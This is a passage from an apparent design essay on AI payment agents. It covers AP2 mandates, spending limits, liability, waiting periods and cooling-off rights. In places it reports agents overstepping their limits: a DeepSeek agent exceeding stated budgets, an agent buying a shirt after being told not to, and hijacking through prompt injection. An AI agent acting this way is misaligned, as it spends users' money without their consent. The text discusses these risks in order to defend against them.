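| What the agent meets | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A browser warning about malware or phishing | Leave the site and tell the user why |
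| A bank's warning that a payment resembles a scam or that the recipient's name doesn't match | Stop, and relay the warning before paying |
| A box confirming that the customer understands or can afford a risk | Let the user read the statement and answer |
| A condition of this purchase, such as "no refunds" | Include it in the payment question, unless the user has shown that they know |
| A general notice to all visitors, such as one about busy phone lines | Continue without interrupting |

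The agent can leave a site when a malware warning appears, because these warnings are rarely wrong. A certificate warning is less conclusive, but the agent should not enter card details on the site until the user knows about the problem.

The user needs to read a bank's scam warning even if their instruction to the agent was clear. In a case like Fiona Philipp's, an agent that answered "No, nobody has told me to move this money" for the customer would keep her from seeing the warning and give the bank a false assurance.

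The same reasoning applies to the broker's box. The agent doesn't know whether the user understands that an option can lose its whole value, and the user's order to buy doesn't show that they do, so the agent has no basis for ticking the box.

When the agent relays a warning, it should identify the source and keep the specific facts. "Your bank warns that this account belongs to J. Marsh, not Marsh Roofing Ltd" gives the user something to check, unlike "There may be a problem with this payment." Scammers also write warnings, such as "Your account is at risk. Transfer your balance now," so the agent should never make a payment because of a warning on a website, although it can safely pause because of one.

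If a new warning appears after the user has approved a payment but before the agent has made it, the agent should ask again, because the user approved the payment without knowing about the warning.

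## Setting spending limits and mandates in advance

A user asked to confirm each of forty small purchases will probably answer carelessly. The user can instead decide once, when there is time to think, what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and until when, and then let it buy within those limits without asking. Because users set these limits themselves, the usual objections to paternalism mostly don't apply. But setting the limits requires more care than confirming a single purchase, since a mistake in a mandate affects every purchase the agent makes under it.

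Many people are not ready to let an agent make payments at all. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

### A purchase under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy, so that the shop and the payment companies can check it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies and covers how much it may pay. Either can be open, setting limits for an order the agent hasn't put together yet, or closed, applying to one exact order.

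Suppose a user wants a particular pair of running shoes once the price falls below £100, and doesn't want to watch the price herself. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate naming the shoes and the permitted shops, and an open payment mandate with the maximum price, the card and an expiry time.
2. A screen called the Trusted Surface shows both mandates to the user. Ordinary software must run this screen, not a language model. She confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and the software adds a digital signature, which would reveal any later change.
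3. The user leaves. When the price drops to £95, the agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed checkout showing the item and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name this key, so no other agent can use them.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds her card, checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token.
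6. The shop checks the order against its own basket and her limits, then requests the money.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If the user is available at the end, she can approve the final order herself, and the agent doesn't need open mandates.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might choose the most expensive permitted shop, but it couldn't charge the wallet £300 for a £100 pair of shoes.

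The first two steps are weaker. The agent drafts the limits, so if the user asked for £50 a month and it wrote £50 per order, every later check would enforce the wrong rule. Only the user can catch this, by reading the screen. In one version of the protocol, she also doesn't hold the signing key. The agent's provider signs for her, and the shop has to trust that the provider obtained her consent.

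The Agent Payments Protocol changed considerably in 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *The Next AI Frontier* that the original version used an "intent mandate" for the user's instructions and a "cart mandate" for the purchase. Version 0.2, which Google released in April, added payments made while the user is away. Google also announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to an industry association that writes open standards.

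Version 0.2 defines no limit for refundability, so a traveler who wants only refundable fares needs a developer to add a custom one. This useful limit seems to have been dropped, since Davis Wright Tremaine lists refundability among the conditions that the original version could record.

It is also unclear how many shops would check a mandate. Lumar, which tracks how ready websites are for agents, had found no verified live use of AP2 by outside companies as of late July 2026. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard designed to work with AP2, applies mandates only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

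### Tokens, wallets and card networks

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, builds the spending limit into the means of payment. The user chooses a product in a chat, sees the final total and confirms. A payment company then turns her card details into a token that only the chosen shop can charge, up to a set amount and before a set time. If the shop tries to charge more, or another shop gets hold of the token, the payment should fail. But each token limits only one purchase, so it can't stop the agent from asking for another token.

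In April 2026, Stripe launched a version of its Link wallet for agents, in which the user has to approve every purchase. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Per-transaction human approval for agent spend*, the user sees the shop, the amount and the agent's explanation on the web or in a phone app. She has to approve before Link releases a card or token restricted to that purchase, so the agent can't pay if she doesn't answer.

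This protects the user well against an agent that acts alone, but the user again gets too many questions. The agent also supplies the details on the approval screen, so a hijacked agent could make a bad purchase look good. Stripe said at launch that it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without approval. A sensible combination would be to let small purchases through automatically, up to a total, and ask the user about the rest.

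Card networks are developing ways to recognize an agent and pass on what its user has allowed. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a Visa scheme that gives agents credentials for banks to verify, and Mastercard tokens that link a particular agent to a customer's account and mandates. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, which keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorized. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would draw on Verifiable Intent and AP2 for new standards. It says members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group.

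EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has published a draft framework that proposes "Intent Services," which would let the companies involved in a card payment register and look up what the customer authorized, PYMNTS reports. These companies don't routinely exchange this information today. EMVCo asked for comments on the draft by September 30, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*.

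Verifying an agent's identity doesn't limit what it spends. Even when a shop is certain that an agent really is acting for a customer, the agent can still buy the wrong thing.

### How a £50 limit allows £1,960

A per-purchase limit doesn't cap total spending. An agent told never to spend more than £50 at a time could still spend £1,960 by making 40 purchases of £49.

A developer could easily write this mistake into an AP2 mandate. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has fields for the amount range of each payment and a recurrence rule for reusing the mandate. If the developer sets the range to £50 and the recurrence to "on demand", the agent can keep buying until the mandate expires. The maximum number of purchases is optional, and the total budget is a separate field.

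A better mandate for household shopping might read:

> Buy groceries and household supplies from Greengate Foods or Harper's Pharmacy. Spend no more than £50 per order and £200 in total. Use only my household card. Don't buy gift cards or start subscriptions. This permission ends at midnight on 30 November 2026. If an order would break one of these rules, don't place it. Show me the item, the price and the rule, and wait for my answer. My approval covers that order only.

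The agent can now make four purchases of £49, totalling £196. A fifth would bring the total to £245, so the wallet should block it.

The payment system can't enforce every line equally well:

| Rule | How AP2 can express it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| £50 per order | Amount range | Wallet |
| £200 in total | Budget, used with the recurrence rule | Wallet, by keeping a running total |
| Two named shops | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Shop and wallet |
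| Groceries and household supplies | No category field, only lists of particular items | Shop, if there is a list |
| Ends on 30 November | Expiry time | Shop and wallet |
| Exceptions | The user approves that order directly | User, then shop and wallet |

The category is the hardest part. Listing every acceptable grocery would be tedious, and the standard rule for item lists doesn't support spreading one list over several orders. Naming the shops is easier, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying gift cards at the supermarket. A developer could define a new limit that excludes them. Under AP2, a shop or wallet that doesn't recognize a limit has to treat the purchase as failing it, and can ask the user to return and approve the order. This is safe, but it may interrupt the user often until shops adopt the new limit.

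AP2 defines the amount range in the smallest unit of a currency, such as pence, but its definition of the budget field doesn't specify a unit, and its example budget is 1,000.00 dollars. A developer who enters 20,000 as a budget, meaning £200 in pence, might authorize £20,000. The budget rule also adds each approved payment to a running total but doesn't mention refunds, so a £49 order may still count against a user's £200 budget after she returns it.

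The approval screen could prevent many of these mistakes by calculating and showing the most the agent could spend. "Your agent could spend up to £200 by 30 November" is much easier to judge than a list of fields. For the badly written mandate, the screen would have to show "There is no limit on the total."

### Limits the agent is only told about

A user can also type "spend no more than £200" into the chat. But this is only an instruction to the model, and the DeepSeek agent in SEAM often exceeded the budgets its user stated.

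*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, Fortune, August 2026) describes how an agent's purchase can go wrong. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The agent provider's records contain the instruction not to buy, the retailer's records show an order through the user's account, and the payment service's records show a charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

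The retailer had no way to know about the user's "do not buy" instruction, because it stayed with the agent provider and the payment happened elsewhere. The user may have given the agent access to her account weeks earlier, and that access still allows it to check out.

Luitel proposes sending the rule with the order. The provider would turn the user's request into a signed record that she approves, and the retailer would check the record before accepting the order. Every company would also file the transaction under the same short-lived reference, so an investigator could connect the records later. In the shirt example, the retailer would block the purchase and the user would get a receipt explaining why. AP2 covers part of this, but only at retailers that support it.

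A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, is studying how agents can prove their authority. It is starting with agents inside organizations and leaving consumer agents for later.

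Until the spending rule can be sent with the order, a user can set the limit on the payment method. A prepaid card holding £200 limits total spending to £200, even at shops that don't support AP2. This works only if the agent can't use another card. If the user's main credit card is saved in her browser, the agent may pay with that when the prepaid card runs out.

A signed mandate still needs software that will refuse to honor it twice. AP2 forbids an agent to approve several orders at once with the same open mandate, but it allows the wallet and the payment companies to reject the extra orders without requiring them to. A wallet that does reject them is the safer choice for someone worried about a hijacked agent, since that agent may not follow the rule.

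### Raising a limit

Suppose a user has limited her clothes shopping to £200 a month because she tends to overspend late at night. At 11 p.m. she has reached the limit and wants a £180 coat. If she can raise the limit immediately, it does little more than a confirmation prompt would. But if raising any of her spending limits takes three days, she may be unable to replace a broken washing machine when she needs to.

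The published AP2 fields include none for raising a limit, but a user can sign a new mandate with a higher limit. The protocol imposes no delay before the agent can use the new mandate, so the wallet or the agent's provider has to add any waiting period.

How quickly a user should be able to raise a spending limit depends on what the limit is for. Some limits protect her from the agent, in case it misreads an order or a malicious website takes it over. She can safely raise those at once, as long as she confirms on a screen that the agent doesn't control. Other limits protect her from her own impulses, and an immediate increase would defeat their purpose. The provider can't tell from a £200 limit which kind she wants, so it should ask when she sets it: "If you want to raise this later, should the change take effect immediately or the next day?"

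Lowering a limit should always take effect immediately, as it already does for deposit limits on British gambling sites. For urgent needs, the user can list exceptions in advance, such as household repairs or travel home, and approve a single purchase without changing the overall limit. The user could deliberately misuse this by calling a coat a repair, but a self-imposed limit doesn't need to be impossible to escape.

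When an order is over the spending limit, the agent should tell the user and let them decide whether to change the limit. It shouldn't suggest an increase itself. Asking for a higher limit is the obvious next step for an agent trying to finish a task, and under AP2 the agent also drafts the new mandate.

### Who pays when the agent goes too far

Under payment law, whether a bank must refund a payment depends mostly on whether the user authorized it. The bank has to refund most or all of an unauthorized payment, but it usually doesn't have to refund an authorized one.

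| Payment | When it counts as unauthorized | Most the user usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | The person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | $50 |
| US debit card | The person had no actual authority and the consumer got no benefit, with an exception for people she gave access to | Up to $500, or more if she reports it late |
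| UK payment | The customer did not consent in the way agreed with her payment provider | £35, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| EU payment | As in the UK | €50, with similar exceptions |

Under Regulation E, the US rule that covers debit cards, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave her card or another means of access to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, this is true even when the person goes beyond what she allowed. If courts treated an AI agent the same way, a user who gave it her debit card and a $50 limit could bear the whole cost of a $500 purchase. They might not, because the rule refers to a "person" and an AI agent isn't one.

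US credit cards look safer, but a shop could argue that an agent with a valid token had apparent authority. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that many issuers and card networks also promise zero liability for unauthorized payments. That promise doesn't settle whether an agent's payment was unauthorized.

In the UK and the EU, the dispute would probably depend on the form of consent. A bank whose terms treat an agent's valid signature as the customer's consent could argue that she agreed to the payment. But a record that someone used her card or account isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorized the payment. She may also be able to claim a refund within eight weeks if she approved a card payment without specifying an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. It would be hard to argue that a £49 order was more than she could have expected if she had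 set a £50 limit.

The same agent error can therefore lead to different results:

- Forty purchases of £49 under the £50 mandate are all authorized, so the user pays £1,960.
- An agent that buys the $30 shirt after being told not to leaves a real dispute, because the user gave it access to the account but not permission for this purchase.
- If a wallet releases £400 despite a signed £50 limit, the user has a much stronger claim. The wallet received the limit and should have refused the payment.

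When a card issuer refunds the user, it can often pass the loss to the shop's side unless the shop proves that the payment was authorized. A signed mandate may provide that proof, so it can help the shop in a dispute just as easily as the customer. Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss. Private guarantees may fill some of the gap, but they don't always protect the user. The payments company Ant International offers a guarantee against risks specific to agents, but it covers merchants, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*.

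### Authorized, but no longer wanted

A mandate can prove that the user approved certain limits and that a purchase fell within them, but not that the purchase was sensible. If a user was drunk or panicking when she signed a mandate to put $40,000 into options, her fingerprint would still identify her and the mandate would still pass every check in the protocol. Deciding in advance helps only if she is thinking more clearly then than she would be at the time of purchase.

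A mandate can go out of date even if the user set it carefully. Suppose a user authorizes $400 for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, then learns that she has to work that weekend and forgets about the mandate. When the sale opens, the agent buys the tickets as instructed. A human agent who knew about the change of plans would have reason to think the authority had ended, but the wallet and the shop check only that the signature is valid.

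Short expiry times reduce this risk, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. It also advises agent providers to give users a way to manage active mandates, but does not cover managing them through outside wallets. A user who cancels a mandate in the agent's app should therefore check whether the wallet will also stop honoring it.

The agent can notify the user before it uses an old mandate. For the shoes, a message such as "They're down to £95. I'll order them at 6 p.m. unless you cancel" requires almost no effort from the user. For concert tickets that sell out in minutes, the agent should send its reminder the day before the sale, because the tickets could be gone before the user answers.

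## Making the user wait

A compulsory wait is stricter than a chance to cancel, because the agent won't carry out the order until the wait ends, however clearly the user repeats it. A request for confirmation takes only seconds to answer, so someone who is furious when she gives an order will still be furious when she confirms it. If the agent waits until morning, she may have calmed down. But users who were calm from the start have to wait too, and a fare they wanted to book can disappear overnight.

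### Why tomorrow's answer might differ

The behavioral economist George Loewenstein described the "hot–cold empathy gap." People in a "hot" state, such as anger, fear, hunger or craving, tend to overestimate how long they will want what they want now. People in a "cold" state underestimate how differently they will behave when they are hot. An agent that makes an angry user wait doesn't have to rely on her answer to "Will you still want this tomorrow?", a prediction she is least able to make while angry.

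Making the user wait relies on the feeling passing in time. Irritation at an email often fades overnight, but grief can last for months, and a craving may come back every evening. A decision made calmly isn't always better, either. A man who has avoided the dentist for years may book an appointment only because a toothache has frightened him, and he might talk himself out of it by morning.

A wait can also help people who aren't feeling strong emotions, because it gives them time to think. Experiments have tested this effect more directly than they have tested whether waiting cools anger.

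### Thinking needs something to think about

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, recruited 122 people online for a session of about three hours that paid $20. Participants did a dull task, counting the zeros in large tables of zeros and ones, which took about a minute per table. They chose how to divide the tables between two one-hour periods, and postponing work usually meant doing more of it. In one choice, a participant could do 40 tables in the first period or 60 in the second.

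Some participants chose as soon as they saw the options, while others waited an hour after seeing them. Those who waited assigned 17% more tables to the first period, and the share of choices that put all the work in that period rose from 46% to 73%.

A third group waited an hour before seeing the options, then chose immediately. Their choices differed by only 3% from those of people who had not waited, and the difference was not statistically significant. An hour's delay therefore had little effect unless people knew what they would be deciding.

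The researchers repeated the main comparison in a laboratory, where participants couldn't talk to anyone, and found a 14% increase. Waiting did not improve scores on unrelated reasoning questions, so it seems to have made people think about this choice without making them more careful in general.

An agent should tell the user the price, the terms and any drawbacks when the wait begins, so that she can think about them before the agent acts. The message "We'll process your request tomorrow" gives her none of this information.

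Imas and colleagues also tested a waiting period in a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for a bag of flour, which gained another bag for each day they saved it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon the same day, 25% redeemed it at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day before the same schedule started. By this measure, the wait changed the choice of about 16 customers in 100, while 75 would have saved the coupon anyway.

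These results are encouraging, but they don't show what a wait does to an angry or frightened person. The online groups were also small, about 30 people each if divided evenly. The researchers could not rule out other explanations for the result in the store. Most importantly, the choices had something close to a right answer, since most people would prefer fewer tables and more flour, while a traveler's decision to buy a non-refundable ticket has no such answer.

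*When waiting to choose increases patience* (Dai and Fishbach, 2013) found that people made more patient choices about money and goods when they learned of the decision a month before making it. Imas and colleagues point out that a month also gives people time to ask friends for advice or learn something new, so the extra thought may not explain the whole effect.

### A pause with a way out

The app "one sec" imposes a much shorter delay. When someone tries to open an app they have chosen to use less, such as Instagram, one sec makes them pause for a few seconds and then offers to close the app. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) found that users often accepted the offer, and that over several weeks they tried to open those apps less often.

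In another online experiment, with social media clips, the researchers tested each part of the app separately. The offer to stop reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but a message encouraging people to reflect did not.

This suggests that when the wait ends, an agent should ask the user again and offer to drop the order, rather than simply carry it out.

This study is limited evidence because its app users had installed the delay themselves, and because opening Instagram, unlike making a large purchase, is a habit people repeat many times a day. Research on such delays is also sparse. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review of 32 studies of tools for cutting screen time, found that only five used friction.

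### Handgun waiting periods

The best evidence on waits in a crisis comes from US states that delay handgun delivery after purchase. A delay could save lives because the crisis passes before the buyer has the gun, or because the inconvenience leads fewer people to own guns. Only the first mechanism is relevant to an agent's waiting period.

*Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) compared how deaths changed in states that altered their rules on gun purchase delays with how they changed in states that didn't. It counted delays caused by permit requirements as well as explicit waiting periods. Many of the changes came from the federal Brady Act, which imposed a five-day wait on many states in 1994 and dropped it in 1998. Purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2–5%, with no statistically significant rise in other suicides.

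A delay could plausibly help prevent suicide. In an earlier draft, Edwards and colleagues cite research showing that a suicidal crisis can be brief and that other people can often interrupt it. Most people who survive a nearly fatal attempt later die of something else. Crisis lines and contact with mental health services are also associated with fewer suicides. If a user seems to be at risk, an agent should help her reach a person straight away, since a timer alone would leave her by herself.

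Other estimates of the effect on suicide vary. *Achieving health equity in US suicides*, a review, quotes a 7–11% reduction. Psychiatric News' *Requiring handgun permits, waiting periods and licenses for concealed carry* reports on a longer study that found a larger difference. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarizes a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, which estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together, has the least encouraging result.

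| Source | Evidence | Gun suicides with a waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | State law changes, 1990–2013 | 2–5% lower |
| *Achieving health equity in US suicides* | Earlier research, quoted in a review | 7–11% lower |
| ICPSR | Arnold and Priestley's 2025 paper | About 5% lower |
| Psychiatric News | State suicide rates, 1981–2024 | 13% lower |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | Effect from the fifth year after a law began | 2% lower (95% interval: 9% lower to 6% higher) |

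All five estimates are reductions, but the last is compatible with no effect. The effect of waiting periods is hard to isolate because states don't adopt them at random and often change other gun laws too. The most reasonable reading is that waiting periods cause a modest reduction.

The evidence on homicide conflicts. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by as much as 17%, or about 750 a year, according to figures cited by Imas and colleagues. Edwards and colleagues found no statistically significant change. They had doubted that cooling off would affect homicide much, because most criminals report getting guns through theft, acquaintances or private sales, where a dealer's waiting period doesn't apply.

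Arnold and Priestley found a similar weakness in the suicide data. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. A wait protects fewer people when they can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

Reducing losses by a few percent matters a great deal when the loss is a life, but it would seldom justify a wait for an ordinary purchase. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a deliberation check, that 5% of users would lose $300 on an order and regret it. If a wait stopped one in twenty of those orders, it would save an average of $0.75 per user (0.05 × 0.05 × $300). The wait would be worthwhile only if the other 95% valued their lost time at less than about $0.79 each. Nobody knows how many regretted purchases a wait would stop, so a provider should measure that before imposing one on everybody.

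### People who had already decided

Divorce rules show how easily a provider could misread such a measurement. Since 2008, South Korean couples who agree to divorce have generally had to wait three months if they have children and one month if they don't. In January 2021, China introduced a 30-day wait for couples who divorce by registering an agreement. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the wait, and both must return within the 30 days after it or the application lapses.

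Registered divorces in China fell sharply in 2021. Some couples probably did change their minds, but others had hurried to divorce before the 30-day wait began, which made the 2021 fall look larger. The rule also let one spouse block the other and required a second joint visit, which some couples may never have managed. Divorces through the courts, where the wait doesn't apply, rose that year, so some couples who would have registered a divorce took a slower and more expensive route instead.

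A provider could make the same mistake by counting every order that users abandon during a wait as a prevented regret. Some of those users will have bought the item themselves, and others will have missed the message asking them to confirm. The provider would have to ask a sample of them what happened.

Abortion waiting periods show how a delay can burden people who have already made up their minds. Many US states have required a set time between a counseling visit and the procedure. In *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and colleagues (2016) followed women after their first visit. Most went on to have the abortion, and they typically waited well over 72 hours because they had to fit a second appointment around work, travel and the clinic's schedule. Many had extra expenses, and some disliked having to dwell on a decision they had already made.

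A minority did not go ahead, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of them would have gone ahead if there had been no wait. People also disagree about whether a state should discourage abortion, but that is separate from whether a delay helps someone decide. For an agent, the relevant finding is that a wait can delay people for much longer than its official length. A 24-hour delay that ends while the user is on a plane may last two days, and if the item sells out in the meantime, she loses the purchase.

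### Holding an order because something looks wrong

Unlike a waiting period, which applies to everyone who makes a certain kind of request, a hold applies only when there are grounds to suspect a particular order. FINRA, which regulates US brokerages under government supervision, has proposed Rule 2166, which would allow holds for suspected fraud. The first version, in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), would have let a firm delay a trade or withdrawal for up to five business days if it reasonably believed that someone was defrauding the customer. The version that FINRA (2026) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August would allow up to ten business days, cover customers of any age and be optional for firms. It still needed the SEC's approval at that point.

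Firms and advocacy groups had asked for the longer hold. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), FINRA said the longer hold would give firms more time to investigate, reach the customer and possibly meet in person.

FINRA intended the delay to give firms a chance to talk to the customer away from the fraudster and explain how the suspected scam works. Time alone may calm an angry person, but a fraud victim may already be calm. He believes something false, and the criminal may phone him every day to keep him believing it, so he could be just as convinced after ten days if the firm said nothing. The January version would have required the firm to explain the delay within two business days to the customer and to a contact he had named in advance, unless it couldn't reach them or suspected them of involvement.

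Fraud, unlike a user's anger, also involves facts that someone other than the user can check, such as who owns the receiving account and whether an investment company exists. And if a thief has taken over the account, the customer never gave the order.

The argument for respecting a person's choice is also weaker here, because someone who has been lied to about where his money is going has not made the informed choice Feinberg wanted to protect. A hold with an explanation might have helped Fiona Philipp more than her bank's two phone calls did.

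Holds still burden people whose orders are genuine. FINRA acknowledged that customers could miss investment opportunities and might feel that a hold intrudes on their autonomy, but couldn't estimate the size of these effects. The American Securities Association, a trade group, objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. A separate FINRA rule already lets firms hold suspicious transactions by older or impaired customers for up to 55 business days, and the August filing would raise that to 145.

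A firm can also abuse its power to delay. Brokerages used to stall when customers moved their accounts to a competitor, and the industry built a fast transfer system to stop this. According to InvestmentNews' *Warren and Wyden press FINRA on ACATS transfer fraud gap* (2026), two US senators say that thieves exploit the system's speed. The thieves open an account in the victim's name at another brokerage and move her savings there before she notices. Fidelity and Vanguard let customers lock outgoing transfers themselves. An AI provider could offer a similar lock, which would slow a thief without letting the provider choose which of the user's orders to delay.

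If an agent's provider places a hold, it should be able to point to specific evidence about the order, such as a recipient whose name doesn't match the account. A large amount is not enough by itself. The provider should immediately tell the user the reason for the hold, when it will end, and how to reach a person who can lift it. The hold should end as soon as the provider has resolved the doubt, even if that takes only ten minutes.

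### Four conditions for a compulsory wait

An agent should impose a wait only if all four of these conditions hold.

1. **The action is hard to reverse.** If the user can return the item or undo the change cheaply, she can act now and correct it later.
2. **Lateness costs little.** This is usually true of a personal email, but often not of a trade or a bet.
3. **The user's state is likely to pass.** There should be some sign of a temporary state, such as an order that contradicts what she said that afternoon. A delay before a gambler can raise his own deposit limit fits this condition well, because he often asks for the increase while chasing losses.
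4. **There is no quick substitute.** A wait does little if the user can open another app and finish the job in a minute. The UK's 24-hour wait for first-time crypto buyers avoids part of this problem by applying across firms.

The third condition is the hardest for an agent to judge and the easiest to abuse, because a provider could call any instruction it dislikes impulsive. If the user says she has been planning this for weeks, the agent should believe her unless it has evidence that she hasn't.

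Just after a breakup, a user tells her agent at 1 a.m. to permanently delete every photo of her former partner from a twelve-year collection with no backup. Another user asks his agent at 11 p.m. to buy a $200 non-refundable ticket to a friend's wedding, at a sale price that ends at midnight.

| Condition | Deleting the photos | Buying the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | Yes, with no backup | Yes |
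| Lateness costs little | Yes, if the photos are out of sight | No, the fare goes up at midnight |
| State likely to pass | Probably, since the breakup has just happened | No sign of a passing state |
| No quick substitute | Yes, since finding the photos by hand would take hours | No, he can buy the ticket on his phone |

The agent can immediately give the first user most of what she wants by moving the photos to a hidden folder. It should tell her that it hasn't deleted them yet and will ask again in a week. An hour would probably be too short for this kind of distress, though no experiment shows that a week is the right length. If she confirms then, the agent should delete the photos without asking her to justify herself.

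The agent should ask the second user one question that includes the price and the refund condition. If he says yes at 11:05, the agent should buy the ticket right away.

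## Cancelling after the purchase

An agent can buy at once and give the user time to change her mind afterward, instead of making her wait. This works only if the law or the seller lets her cancel, and if she does so in time.

### Where buyers have a right to cancel

Withdrawal rights began with door-to-door sales. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the US rules to a 1964 British law on buying in installments. The main US rule today is the Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the FTC's *Buyer's remorse*, it gives people three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or workplace, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or fairground. Since the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) took effect, the minimum sale has been $25 at home and $130 elsewhere.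 The rule doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, so an American whose agent orders a laptop from a website usually has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) goes much further, letting consumers withdraw from most distance contracts, such as online orders, within 14 days without giving a reason. The 14 days run from delivery for goods and from the day of the contract for services. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013 give much the same right.

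An agent can't assume that the right exists, though. European Union law makes several exceptions, including goods made to order, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms and events booked for a particular date. The withdrawal rules don't apply at all to passenger transport, gambling, or financial products whose price moves with the market. The right therefore helps with ordinary shopping but not with the orders that can hurt a user most, such as the non-refundable flight, the £500 bet and the $40,000 in options. It doesn't cover a resignation either, because that isn't a consumer purchase.

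The buyer must also be a consumer and the seller a business. A freelancer who needs a laptop mainly for work doesn't qualify, and neither does someone who buys one from a private seller on a marketplace. The agent should check both points before telling the user she can return a purchase.

Since June 19, 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* explains that Germany proposed it to make withdrawing from an online contract as easy as entering into one. The customer clicks a button labelled "withdraw from contract here" or similar, then confirms. The duty applies to any seller that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based, according to Mondaq's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026*. The button adds to the existing ways of withdrawing, as K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal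 Button Requirement* (2026) notes, so customers can still withdraw by email.

Each member state has to write the button requirement into its own law. Shortly before the deadline, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that France and Germany had done so but Belgium had not. The button's standard wording should help agents as well as people, since software can find a control more easily when every shop gives it much the same name.

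The rules may change again. Under its 2026 work program, the European Commission was to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year. The act would cover how businesses treat consumers online. A proposal has no effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it, so a designer should work from the current rules.

### Pressure at the door and goods unseen

Eidenmüller points out in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* that a withdrawal right weakens the principle that people must keep their promises. Lawmakers have therefore needed reasons for it. For door-to-door sales, the reason was pressure on the buyer. Witnesses told the FTC in 1971 that salesmen posed as survey takers and stayed until the householder signed, often because she was too polite to throw them out. She also had no chance to compare prices. For online sales, the European Union gives a different reason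 in its directive's preamble, that the buyer can't see the goods before she orders them.

In a 2000 article that Sovern quotes, Pamaria Rekaiti and Roger Van den Bergh put these reasons in economic terms. They argue that cooling-off periods respond to irrational behavior, the brief monopoly a seller has in the customer's home, and buyers knowing less than sellers.

Some of these reasons apply to an agent's purchases better than others. A user who names a product and tells her agent to buy it hasn't faced a salesman, and the agent can compare twenty shops before it pays. But she may not have looked at the photographs, so she may know even less about the product than an ordinary online shopper. The case for letting her inspect the laptop at home is therefore at least as strong as it is for that shopper.

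The user may still have given the order under pressure, because she read in an advertisement that the sale ended at midnight or because she was upset. A right to withdraw helps in those cases too, and she can use it without proving that she was pressured or upset.

### How rarely people cancel

Few people use the American rights. Sovern surveyed sellers in 2010 and reviewed three earlier studies.

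| Study | Who answered | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 1969 (one-day right) | Dealers | Only seven dealers said that customers had used the right |
| FTC consumer survey, 1981 | More than 1,400 consumers, some of whom had bought from door-to-door sellers | None under the FTC's rule |
| FTC industry survey, 1981 | 100 executives | 0.3% of contracts, within three days |
| Sovern, 2010 | 155 sellers, mostly home improvement contractors | 35% said customers never canceled; another 29% said fewer than 1% did |

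The rules may work even if few buyers use them. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% of buyers were very satisfied, so most had no reason to cancel. The threat of cancellation might also have made sellers behave better, though Sovern doubts this because buyers almost never cancel. Only 10.7% of the businesses he called agreed to answer, and he suspects that the most aggressive sellers were among those who refused.

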